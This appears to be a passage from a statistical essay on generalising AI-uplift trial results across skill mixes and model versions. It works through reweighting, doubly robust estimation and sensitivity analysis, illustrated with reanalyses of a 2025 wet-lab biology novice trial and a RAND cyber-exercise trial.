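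This assumption is hard to maintain because AI systems change quickly. In *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026) discuss a related problem in medical trials that add and drop treatments while they are running. To average a treatment's effect over a period when nobody could receive it, researchers must extrapolate in a way they cannot check against the data. Bofill Roig and colleagues recommend averaging only over periods when both the treatment and the control were available. Using an uplift figure from a model that has since been replaced to estimate uplift from the new model requires the same kind of extrapolation. Reweighting by skill does not solve this problem, because no participant used the new model.

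### Why random assignment no longer protects a wrong regression

In the invented trial, the logistic regression without an interaction got the sample's average right but every skill group's uplift wrong (about 12.5, 18.5 and 18.5 points instead of 20, 15 and 5). Averaging the same predictions over other populations gives this:

| Population | Correct average | Average from the wrong regression |
|---|---|---|
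| Trial sample | 15.5 points | 15.5 points |
| Novice target | 19.3 points | 13.1 points |
| Skilled target | 9.5 points | 17.9 points |

The regression reverses the order of the two targets. In the AI arm, its predicted success rates are 3.75 points too low for the low-skill group, 1.75 too high for the middle group and 6.75 too high for the high-skill group. These errors cancel exactly when weighted by the sample's shares, as the zero-sum property guarantees, but they make the prediction 3.1 points too low when weighted by the novice target's shares. The fitting procedure can't prevent this because it has no outcomes from the target to match.

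Dahabreh and colleagues' tutorial recommends fitting a separate regression in each arm, which is equivalent to including every interaction with treatment. That is enough here because skill has only three levels. With a continuous score, the fitted curve must also have roughly the right shape over the range of scores in the target population.

### Weights instead of a regression

Researchers can avoid modelling the outcome by weighting the sample to match the target's skill mix. Each participant's weight is their skill group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. For the novice target, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for low skill, 0.08/0.3 = 0.27 for middle skill and 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 for high skill. The 50 low-skill people in the AI arm then count as 90, the 30 middle-skill people as 8 and the 20 high-skill people as 2. The weighted success rate is 31.9% in the AI arm and 12.6%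 in the control arm, again a difference of 19.3 points.

With many characteristics, there are too many combinations to compare shares one by one, so researchers append the trial data to a dataset from the target population and fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two each person came from. Each participant's weight is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is their predicted probability of being in the trial. This weight is the odds of being in the target dataset instead. If the participants are identifiable members of the target population, the weight is $1/p$.

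In 2010, Cole and Stuart used participation weights to extend the results of an HIV drug trial to everyone diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, they estimated the probabilities of participation by logistic regression. Nguyen and colleagues reused Cole and Stuart's target data with a synthetic copy of the trial. People under 30 made up 11% of the synthetic trial and 34% of the target population, while women made up 16% and 27%. After weighting, both arms matched the target on age group, sex and race to within about a percentage point. This check is worth making, but it covers only the characteristics used in the weights.

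Weights tend to make estimates noisy, because a few participants may stand for many people. In the skilled target, each high-skill participant counts 15 times as much as a low-skill one, and the 100 people in an arm provide about as much information as 47 equally weighted people would. A predicted probability of participation near zero produces a huge weight and signals poor overlap. An outcome regression does not reveal poor overlap by itself, so these probabilities are worth checking even when the analysis uses no weights.

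Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They average the regression's predictions over the target and then add the weighted average of its residuals in the trial. The wrong regression above gives an uplift of 13.1 points for the novice target. Adding the weighted residuals raises the with-AI rate by 3.1 points and lowers the without-AI rate by the same amount, which brings the uplift back to 19.3 points. The estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome regression or the participation model is right.

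Dahabreh and colleagues' tutorial compared the methods in 100,000 simulated trials per scenario. The results below are for trials of about 200 people drawn from a cohort of 2,000, where people who would benefit more were more likely to join. The outcome is a continuous score with random noise of variance 1.

| Method | Average error | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial average, not transported | 0.77 | 0.08 |
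| Outcome regression | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Weights | 0.00 | 4.45 |
| Weights, rescaled | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| Doubly robust, rescaled weights | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Rescaling makes the weights add up to the number of people in the target, which keeps estimates within the possible range. Outcome regression looks best partly because every model in these simulations was correct. The doubly robust estimator had about twice the variance of outcome regression, a reasonable trade-off because it can still be right when one of its two models is wrong. However, it can do worse than outcome regression alone when the outcome model is wrong and the weights are very uneven.

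The tutorial also used the heart-surgery trial described earlier to estimate the effect of surgery in patients who had refused randomisation. Among participants, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points. For those who refused, the estimated reduction was 1.3 points by outcome regression, 1.9 by weighting and 1.4 by the doubly robust methods, all with intervals that included zero. Close agreement between the methods suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it is not evidence against an unmeasured characteristic that changes the effect of surgery, because all the methods used the same measured characteristics.

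### Which characteristics to measure

Which characteristics researchers need to measure depends on what they assume stays the same between populations. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, distinguish two assumptions. Under homogeneity "in measure", people with the same measured characteristics have the same effect in both populations on one chosen scale, such as the difference in success rates. Researchers then need only the characteristics that predict the size of the effect on that scale. Under homogeneity "in distribution", such people also have the same success rates in both populations, both with and without AI. Researchers then need every cause of success that differs between the populations, including causes unrelated to AI.

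"AI would raise success in the novice target by 19.3 points" is therefore a safer claim than "31.9% of the novice target would succeed with AI". The first could hold even if the novices had better equipment than the participants, as long as the equipment adds the same amount to the success rate in both arms. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider homogeneity in distribution implausible in many realistic studies. The tutorial recommends including as many predictors of the outcome as possible, even when only the difference matters, because researchers seldom know which predictors are effect modifiers. In a small trial, this advice has to be weighed against the harm too many covariates do to confidence intervals.

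Assuming homogeneity in measure means choosing a measure, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose low-skill people in some target succeed 20% of the time without AI, rather than 10% as in the trial. Their success rate with AI depends on which measure carries over:

| Measure assumed to carry over | Value in the trial | Success with AI in the target | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 20 points | 40% | 20 points |
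| Ratio of success rates | 3 | 60% | 40 points |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 49% | 29 points |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.78 | 38% | 18 points |

Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022), in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*, prove that the difference and the ratio of success rates can both carry over from the trial to a new population only if the treatment has no average effect or if the success rates themselves are the same in both populations. The paper finds no logical reason why ratios should in general be more stable than differences, though many epidemiologists expect them to be. In uplift studies, the ratio can also give impossible answers. For example, a ratio of 3 would turn an unaided success rate of 40% into 120%.

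The argument for the last row assumes that AI never turns a success into a failure. In that case, of every 90 low-skill people in the trial who would have failed alone, 20 (22%) succeeded because of AI. If AI helps the same proportion of the 80% who would fail alone in the target population, the uplift is 17.8 points. Huitfeldt and colleagues derive this rule from a model in which certain background factors decide who responds to treatment, and those factors are equally common in both populations. The rule can be badly wrong if the treatment often has the opposite effect on some people, as AI does when it leads users to abandon correct answers.

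### How large an error would matter

Researchers can calculate how strong an unknown modifier would have to be to change a conclusion, even though they can't measure its effect. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues define $\delta(X)$ as the uplift of participants with skill $X$ minus the uplift of people in the target with the same skill. Subtracting the average of $\delta$ over the target corrects the transported estimate. In the example of the frequent AI users, $\delta$ is 20 − 12 = 8 points for low skill and zero for the other groups, so the correction is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points, which lowers the estimate from 19.3 to 12.1.

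In practice $\delta$ is unknown, so researchers try a range of values. One guide to the range is how much the effect varies between the groups they measured. In the invented trial, the effect differs by up to 15 points between the three skill groups. If $\delta$ could be anything from −15 to 15 in every group, the average uplift for the novice target could be anything from 4.3 to 34.3 points, before allowing for chance. Removing the uplift altogether would take a $\delta$ of 19.3.

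The paper's example uses a ten-centre hepatitis C trial. The researchers treated one centre as the trial and another as the target, choosing two whose estimated effects on platelet counts differed. They tried values of $\delta$ from −60 to 60 (in thousands of platelets per millilitre), based on how much results varied across the ten centres. The estimated effect changed sign only when $\delta$ fell below about −25 to −30. The method suits outcomes without a fixed limit. With pass-or-fail tasks, a large $\delta$ may imply success rates below 0% or above 100%.

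The range can be much narrower if the trial recorded the modifier and only the target's data lack it. Nguyen and colleagues fit a regression that includes the modifier and then try different values for its average in the target. If the researchers in the invented trial had asked about AI use, they would know that frequent users in the low-skill group gain 30 points and the others 10. With a proportion $p$ of frequent users among the target's low-skill people, the average uplift for the novice target is

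$$0.9\,(10+20p)+1.3=10.3+18p\ \text{points}.$$

If evidence showed that $p$ is between 5% and 30%, the average would be between 11.2 and 15.7 points. In the HIV example, severe immune suppression was recorded in the trial but not in the target population. As the assumed share of the target population with severe immune suppression increased from 20% to 60%, the estimated gain in CD4 count (a measure of immune health) rose only from 36.2 to 39.3 without weighting, and fell only from 38.4 to 37.5 with weighting.

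The method fails if the trial did not record the modifier either. This corrects a claim in a 2017 paper by some of the same researchers. A short question about AI use before random assignment is therefore far more useful than trying to reconstruct the answer later.

### Errors in measuring skill

Nguyen and colleagues also assume that researchers measure every characteristic without error, and in the same way in the trial and the target. Skill tests do not measure skill perfectly. Suppose that a quarter of the results on the invented trial's skill test are due entirely to luck, and that these results are "low" 50% of the time, "middle" 30% and "high" 20%, whatever the person's real skill. Each measured group then contains some people who belong in another group, and the differences in uplift between the groups shrink by a quarter. The uplifts for people who test as low, middle and high are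 18.9, 15.1 and 7.6 points instead of 20, 15 and 5.

The sample's average is still 15.5 because the misplaced people are still in it. But the transported averages are wrong, even with the target's true skill shares. The estimate is 18.4 points for the novice target instead of 19.3, and 11.0 for the skilled target instead of 9.5. Both estimates are a quarter of the way from the correct value to the trial's average.

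Giving the target population the same faulty test makes the error larger. The skilled target's true shares of 10%, 30% and 60% would appear as 20%, 30% and 50%, and the estimated uplift would be 12.1 points. When skill is measured poorly, a small change in the estimate after transporting it to the target population may mean only that the adjustment was incomplete.

A mismatch between measures may be more serious. The trial might measure skill with a practical test while the only figures for the workforce are job titles or years of experience, and no formula can determine which job titles correspond to "middle" on the test. Nguyen and colleagues advise trial designers to record characteristics in the same way as the common population surveys in their field.

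### Not knowing the target's skill mix

If the other assumptions hold, the average uplift for any mix of the three skill groups is between 5 and 20 points. Rough knowledge of the target population can narrow this range considerably. Suppose the low-skill share of the novice target is between 70% and 95%, and the rest includes four middle-skill people for every high-skill person. The average uplift is then between 17.9 and 19.7 points, a range that is small compared with a standard error of 7 points.

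When the skill shares come from a random survey of the target, chance error in the survey usually matters less than who the survey reaches. A survey of only 100 people would contribute about half a point of standard error to the skilled target's average. Because independent errors combine by their squares, the total standard error would barely change from 9.9.

Researchers often describe the target population using data on people who already use the treatment, because the records cover only them. Chiu and Dahabreh (2022), in *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses*, warn that this changes which population's average they estimate. For example, an employer might have skill data only for staff who have switched on the company's AI assistant. If the whole workforce matches the skilled target but these users are 30% low, 40% middle and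 30% high skill, the estimated average uplift is 13.5 points instead of 9.5.

The 13.5 may not be the right average for the users either. People who choose to use the assistant may differ from trial participants of the same skill in ways that affect how much they gain, such as enthusiasm or the kind of work they do. Chiu and Dahabreh show that, in that case, the result need not be the average effect for any population of interest.

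## Novices in a wet laboratory

The largest public trial of AI assistance in hands-on biology ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices an equipped laboratory and left them to work out how to do five tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. About half were from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After four hours of training in using chatbots, 76 people were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Firewalls blocked AI tools in the control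 arm, including the AI summaries on search engines. Four people in that arm later admitted to using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

The tasks were a pipetting warm-up, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Staff who did not know which arm a sample came from judged whether it met a fixed standard. The primary outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

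| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

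The primary result rests on nine successes, five in the control arm and four in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At least for people like the participants, the interval rules out an uplift as large as either of these, but not a smaller one. The team calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

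Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, with P = 0.059 in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and so gives a smaller P value than a two-sided test would. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across four tasks, but these comparisons overlap heavily because someone who never starts a task counts as failing every later step. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 separate experiments.

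None of the figures in the table adjusts for skill, and they describe only the 153 people who took part.

### Leaving out people who missed sessions

Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people, 64 in each arm, who had kept to the programme, which for nearly everyone meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, an uplift of 17.2 percentage points with an interval from 1.5 to 31.8 (P = 0.025).

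Restricting the analysis to participants who kept attending estimates a different quantity from baseline adjustment, which keeps everyone in the analysis and uses characteristics they had before randomisation. Attendance comes after randomisation, so AI may affect it. A chatbot might keep a struggling participant interested for another month, or give bad advice that leads the participant to stop coming.

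Suppose, for example, that AI has no effect on anyone's success and that 42 of 76 people succeed in each arm. Twelve people in each arm miss too many sessions. In the control arm they are a typical mix, seven who succeed and five who fail. In the AI arm, all twelve gave up after bad advice and would have failed anyway. Removing them leaves 35 successes out of 64 in the control arm (55%) and 42 out of 64 in the AI arm (66%), so the restricted comparison shows a false uplift of 11 points.

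Nothing published suggests that this happened. The restriction removed 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm, and the success rates imply that two of those removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture. The AI arm therefore had 11 more successes than the control arm both before and after the exclusions. The uplift grew because this difference was divided by 64 people per arm instead of 76 or 77. However, the absentees in the two arms may still have differed in ways that their numbers don't show.

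If the same people would have attended regularly in either arm, then 17.2 points is a fair estimate of the average uplift for regular attenders. Someone worried about a determined novice may care more about this group than about everyone in the trial, but the figure is not an average for the full sample. The rule also included anyone who finished all five tasks early, whatever their attendance, so in principle the outcome could affect who was counted.

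### Hypothetical participants

With so few successes at most tasks, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to pool all five in one Bayesian model. A Bayesian model combines the data with initial assumptions about plausible values (priors) and returns a range of probable answers, called a credible interval. Theirs is a logistic regression for the probability $p_{ij}$ that person $i$ succeeds at task $j$, which in outline is

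$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha_j+\beta_jA_i+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ reflects how easy the task is, $\beta_j$ is the effect of AI on that task, and $u_i$ is the person's skill. The $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ for the five tasks come from common distributions, so data from the other tasks help estimate the parameters for a task with few successes.

The skill term, $u_i$, is a random effect. Nobody tested participants' skill before the trial, so the model estimates it from how many tasks each person completed, assuming that skill follows a bell curve with the same centre and spread in both arms. Random assignment makes the assumption of a shared centre and spread reasonable. For any one person in the AI arm, though, the model cannot distinguish high skill from a large benefit from the AI.

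Including skill made the model much better at predicting results that were not used to fit it, raising its score from −362.7 to −309.0, where closer to zero is better. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at others, even among participants recruited for their inexperience. This is partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt virus production.

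The researchers then used the model to predict results for hypothetical participants doing hypothetical tasks. In effect, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a skill level from the bell curve, whose spread $\sigma$ comes from the 153 participants.
2. Draw a difficulty and an AI effect from the distributions estimated from the five tasks.
3. Calculate the chance of success with AI and without it.
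4. Repeat many times and divide the average success rate with AI by the average without it.

The resulting ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The paper calls this an "out-of-sample" estimate, but every hypothetical person comes from a curve fitted to the people recruited, so the estimate may not apply to a wider population. If $\sigma$ is 1 and a participant of average skill has a 20% chance of succeeding at some task, the model will generate people with a 40% chance, one standard deviation above average, and people with an 8% chance, one standard deviation below. The model includes no data on how common such people are among laboratory technicians or would-be attackers. If Active Site had recruited virologists, the same four steps would have simulated a population of virologists instead.

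Applying a result to another population requires knowing that population's skill mix, which researchers cannot find out when skill is defined as $u_i$. They can ask people about their degrees or give them a short test, but $u_i$ exists only for people who have attempted the trial's tasks. The equation also gives everyone the same odds ratio on a given task, so it fixes in advance whether more skilled people gain more or less.

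The hypothetical tasks have a similar limitation. Five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the estimate depends more on the priors. Two of the five are also linked, because some of the AI arm's lead in virus production may result from its earlier lead in cell culture.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, gives a best estimate of uplift "for the average novice" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This is the statistical model's interval for the three core tasks together. The average novice here resembles the people who signed up, most of them science students who could spend four hours in a laboratory every weekday for eight weeks.

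The model's central estimate for those core tasks is a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Nine successes are too little evidence on their own, so the model relies on the other results, in which the AI arm was mostly ahead. This is sensible, but the positive estimate depends on AI having broadly similar effects across tasks, and cloning may be an exception.

A ratio of 1.42 would add about 4 percentage points to the success rate on a task that 10% of people can do unaided, and 21 points on one that half can do unaided.

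### Who gained more

The skill mix would not matter if everyone gained the same number of points. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI varied with three characteristics, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

| Characteristic | P value for interaction | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) |
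| Prior biology experience | 0.27 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) |
| Prior experience with language models | 0.12 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |

The last column shows the factor by which AI's odds ratio changes when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means no change, and all three intervals include 1. The paper accurately reports that the analyses found no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but a trial of 153 people could hardly have detected one.

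Consider a trial of $n$ people, half of them with AI, in which outcomes within each arm have a standard deviation of $s$. The standard error of the average uplift is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as less and more experienced, and estimate the uplift in each. Each estimate uses half the people, so its standard error is $2s/\sqrt{n/2}$. The difference between the two estimates contains the error of both:

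$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n/2}}=\frac{4s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference in uplift between the groups is twice that of the average uplift. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a difference as large as the average uplift takes a trial four times the size of one that can detect the average uplift. Detecting a difference half as large takes a trial 16 times the size.

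For cell culture, the standard error is about 7.8 points for the average uplift and 15.5 for the difference between two halves of the sample. A true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) to have an 80% chance of reaching significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The difference between the halves would so have to be about 44 points. For example, one half might gain 35 points while the other lost 8.

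More plausible differences would require a far larger trial:

| What the trial is to detect | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| An average uplift of 13.6 points | about 390 |
| One half gaining 20.4 points, the other 6.8 | about 1,600 |
| One half gaining 17.0 points, the other 10.2 | about 6,300 |

A trial with 153 people has about a 14% chance of detecting the difference in the second row, where one group gains three times as much as the other.

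The intervals are more informative than the P values. The next table gives the result for experience with language models in percentage points. The conversion assumes that people of average experience succeeded at their arm's overall rate, and uses the paper's estimate that each standard deviation of experience multiplied the control arm's odds of success by 1.35.

| Ratio of odds ratios | Uplift, one standard deviation below average | Uplift, one standard deviation above |
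|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (lower limit) | 38 points | −17 points |
| 0.57 (estimate) | 26 points | 0 points |
| 1 (no interaction) | 14 points | 12 points |
| 1.16 (upper limit) | 11 points | 15 points |

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that AI helps inexperienced users a great deal and experienced users not at all. One would expect the opposite if practice with chatbots increases uplift, and the result may well be due to chance (P = 0.12). But the data fit this pattern at least as well as they fit a constant uplift. Applying the 13.6 points to a population of regular chatbot users means relying on the third row of this table, which the trial gives no particular reason to prefer.

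### When each characteristic was measured

Timing adds to the difficulty, because the surveys and tests of participants' ability came after randomisation. Randomisation took place before the first laboratory session, but Hong and colleagues report that the baseline surveys took place at session 5, and they gave the nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the study.

By session 5, participants had spent about 16 hours in the laboratory, and half of the participants had worked with a chatbot. Answers about age or highest degree could not have changed in that time, but others could have. Participants may rate their previous experience with language models differently after a week of using them for hours a day than after a week without them. The biology survey asked about techniques that participants were practising by then, and a week of failed pipetting may lower someone's view of what they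 could do before.

As the invented trial showed, adjusting for a skill score that AI has altered can distort even the average uplift for the sample. The size of the distortion depends on how well the score predicts success. Suppose a week with chatbots raised the AI arm's reported experience with language models by 0.3 standard deviations. Given the associations in the paper, adjusting for the altered answers would move the estimated uplift for cell culture by only about 0.3 points, because experience with language models hardly predicted success. Prior biology experience predicted it even less. Adjusting for these surveys is therefore fairly safe but would add almost no precision.

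Nonverbal reasoning was the only characteristic that clearly predicted success at cell culture, with each standard deviation multiplying the odds by 1.91. It would be the most useful measure to adjust for, but people took the test only after eight weeks in their assigned arm. Only 127 people took it, presumably mostly those who had stayed to the end, so an analysis that uses the scores also selects people by something that happened after randomisation. The AI arm scored slightly lower on average (114.4 compared with 115.5), and adjusting for that gap would raise the cell culture uplift by roughly 1 point. This would be a correction if the gap was there by chance from the start, but it would introduce an error of the same size if different people dropped out of the two arms or if the eight weeks left people in one arm more tired. The scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

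The researchers also tested whether AI's effect varied with the number of YouTube searches a participant made (P = 0.38). These searches took place during the trial, and AI probably affected their number, since people with chatbots made fewer internet searches overall. A participant who searches YouTube heavily despite having a chatbot may be quite different from one who does so because they have no chatbot. Comparing the two does not isolate the effect of AI, and the number of searches cannot be used as a measure of baseline skill.

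Within the AI arm, people who used the models more did not do significantly better. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring more success. The evidence is weak, because struggling participants may ask for more help, as in the logic-puzzle experiment. The interval is also wide, ranging from a 29% reduction in the odds of success to a 2.7-fold increase per standard deviation of use.

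The researchers stratified the randomisation by one characteristic, whether a participant preferred to work in the morning or the afternoon, to make sure there was enough laboratory space. A ten-minute skill test on the day of the chatbot training would have given them a far better variable for adjustment.

### A newer model is a different treatment

All the averages above are for access to mid-2025 models, and the available models changed during the trial. The AI arm gained GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that such trials measure a model's capability combined with participants' ability to use it. A better model can raise the uplift of the same people, and the raw results do not show by how much.

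Transcripts of the conversations offer some clues. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published a reanalysis of the cloning task, the one core task at which the AI arm did worse. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* separates the part done on a computer, where participants choose materials and a method, from the part done by hand.

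In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested other items as well as the right ones. The reanalysis used laboratory notebooks to check what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials and another four the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

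The 41% is a success rate within the AI arm, not an uplift, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper limit. People who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the recoding changes what one should expect from a model that gives the right advice. Suppose that a newer model had led all 60 people to the right choices:

| Success by hand among the 31 who had chosen wrongly | Success at cloning in the AI arm | Uplift over the control arm's 18.4% |
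|---|---|---|
| None of them | 15.6% | −2.8 points |
| Half the rate of the other 29 | 23.9% | 5.5 points |
| The same rate as the other 29 | 32.2% | 13.8 points |

Every row has the same population and mix of skill, so reweighting the 2025 results by skill could not produce the second or third row.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did. If novices write worse prompts than experts, this second improvement will probably help novices more, so the relationship between skill and uplift may change along with the average. A regression fitted to the 2025 trial would then misestimate the newer models' uplift at each skill level as well as for the whole group.

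The obvious way to test newer models is to run the trial again, but this is slow. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year or, in a critical period, running one continuously and recruiting new participants as models appear. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial that already has participants is comparatively easy.

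Researchers can also randomise the model itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this on a software problem, giving participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison measures the gain from one model to the next. Measuring uplift over working without AI would still require a control arm, or an earlier trial of the older model on the same task with similar people.

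## Cyber exercises across skill levels

RAND designed its trial for UK AISI to compare people at different skill levels. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people hacking exercises in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and half could use chatbots running leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the three exercises was a chain of steps leading to a complete simulated attack, and some chains were much harder than others.

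On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Almost nobody in either arm completed the harder chains. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues report limited evidence that novices gain more.

### Reweighting the two tiers

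If a share $p$ of a target population are novices and the rest are technical people, the transported uplift on the easiest chain is

$$18p+5(1-p)=5+13p\ \text{points}.$$

The average uplift is 15.4 points in a population with 80% novices and 7.6 points in one with 20%. Both figures assume that the target population uses the trial's definition of a novice. A workforce survey that counts everyone with a computing degree as technical may use a different one.

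The uncertainty in each tier carries over to both averages. Writing $s_N$ and $s_T$ for the standard errors of the novice and technical estimates, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{p^2s_N^2+(1-p)^2s_T^2}.$$

In a trial of about this size, two equally large tiers would each have about 39 people per arm. If success rates are between 20% and 80%, each tier's uplift then has a standard error of 9 to 11 points. The results below use 10 points for both tiers. The intervals depend on these assumptions and are not RAND's own.

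| Population | Average uplift | Illustrative 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All novices | 18 points | −2 to 38 |
| 80% novices | 15.4 points | −1 to 32 |
| 20% novices | 7.6 points | −9 to 24 |
| All technical | 5 points | −15 to 25 |

The difference of 7.8 points between the two mixed populations is even less certain. It equals 0.6 times the difference between the tiers, and its interval runs from about −9 to 24 points. Tiers of unequal size would make one average more precise and the other less precise. If two-thirds of participants were novices, the standard error would be about 7 points for the population with 80% novices and 10 points for the one with 20%.

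An analyst might therefore prefer to assume that everyone gains equally. Pooling the equal tiers gives an average of 11.5 points for any population, with a standard error of 7, but that average is wrong for most populations if novices gain more. A Bayesian model gives estimates in between. If the analyst believes beforehand that the true difference between tiers is probably within about 10 points of zero (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10), the estimated difference shrinks from 13 points to 4.3, and the averages for the two mixed populations become 12.8 and 10.2 points. The data are too weak to decide between these answers and the original 15.4 and 7.6.

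### Evidence from competitions

Results from hacking competitions give some support to the idea that AI helps weaker participants more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes one with 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and the top 5% were ranked by their performance in the competition itself, not by baseline skill.

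*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Under time pressure, many teams that had planned to work alongside an AI assistant handed it whole tasks instead. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise. Experts wrote detailed prompts and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts or repeated the same one, hoping for a better answer. The study does not present this gap as inevitable.

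Both patterns can be real, and which matters more depends on the task and on how much guidance the tool needs. The 13-point difference in the RAND trial is the net result of both patterns for chatbots on one exercise.

### When almost nobody succeeds

If nobody can complete an exercise with or without AI, the measured uplift is zero in every skill tier, and the population average is zero however the tiers are weighted. This floor effect can make AI seem to help novices and technical people equally, when the exercise was too hard to show a difference.

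Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, where AI gives people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Such a gain can disappear from the completion rate. In a hypothetical five-step chain, AI raises the chance of passing the first step from 50% to 80% and has no effect on the other four. People who reach the later steps pass each one 70% of the time on an easy chain and 30% of the time on a hard one.

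| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the first step | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Completing the easy chain | 12% | 19.2% | 7.2 points |
| Completing the hard chain | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2 points |

AI gives the same help in all three rows, but a trial of 157 people would almost certainly find no uplift on the hard chain. Finding no uplift there is therefore weak evidence about uplift on an easier chain.

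It is also a poor guide to results with a stronger model, because completion depends on passing every step, and a modest improvement at each one can turn an exercise that nobody completes into one that many people do. If a new model raised the pass rate on each of the four later steps from 30% to 50%, 5% of people would complete the hard chain. If it raised the rate to 80%, about 33% would.

Floor effects also distort averages across exercises. If the uplift on both harder chains is counted as zero, novices average 6 points over the three chains and technical participants average 1.7. The population with 80% novices then averages 5.1 points instead of 15.4. Adding a fourth exercise that nobody could complete would lower the figure further, even though the people and the AI were the same. Reporting each exercise separately, along with the number of steps people completed, avoids this problem.

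Zero successes would still set an upper limit on the true success rate. If none of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, a rate above about 4% would be unlikely for similar people using the same models for the same amount of time.

### Faster among those who finished

Among participants who completed an exercise, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. The ratios exclude those who did not finish, and AI can change who finishes.

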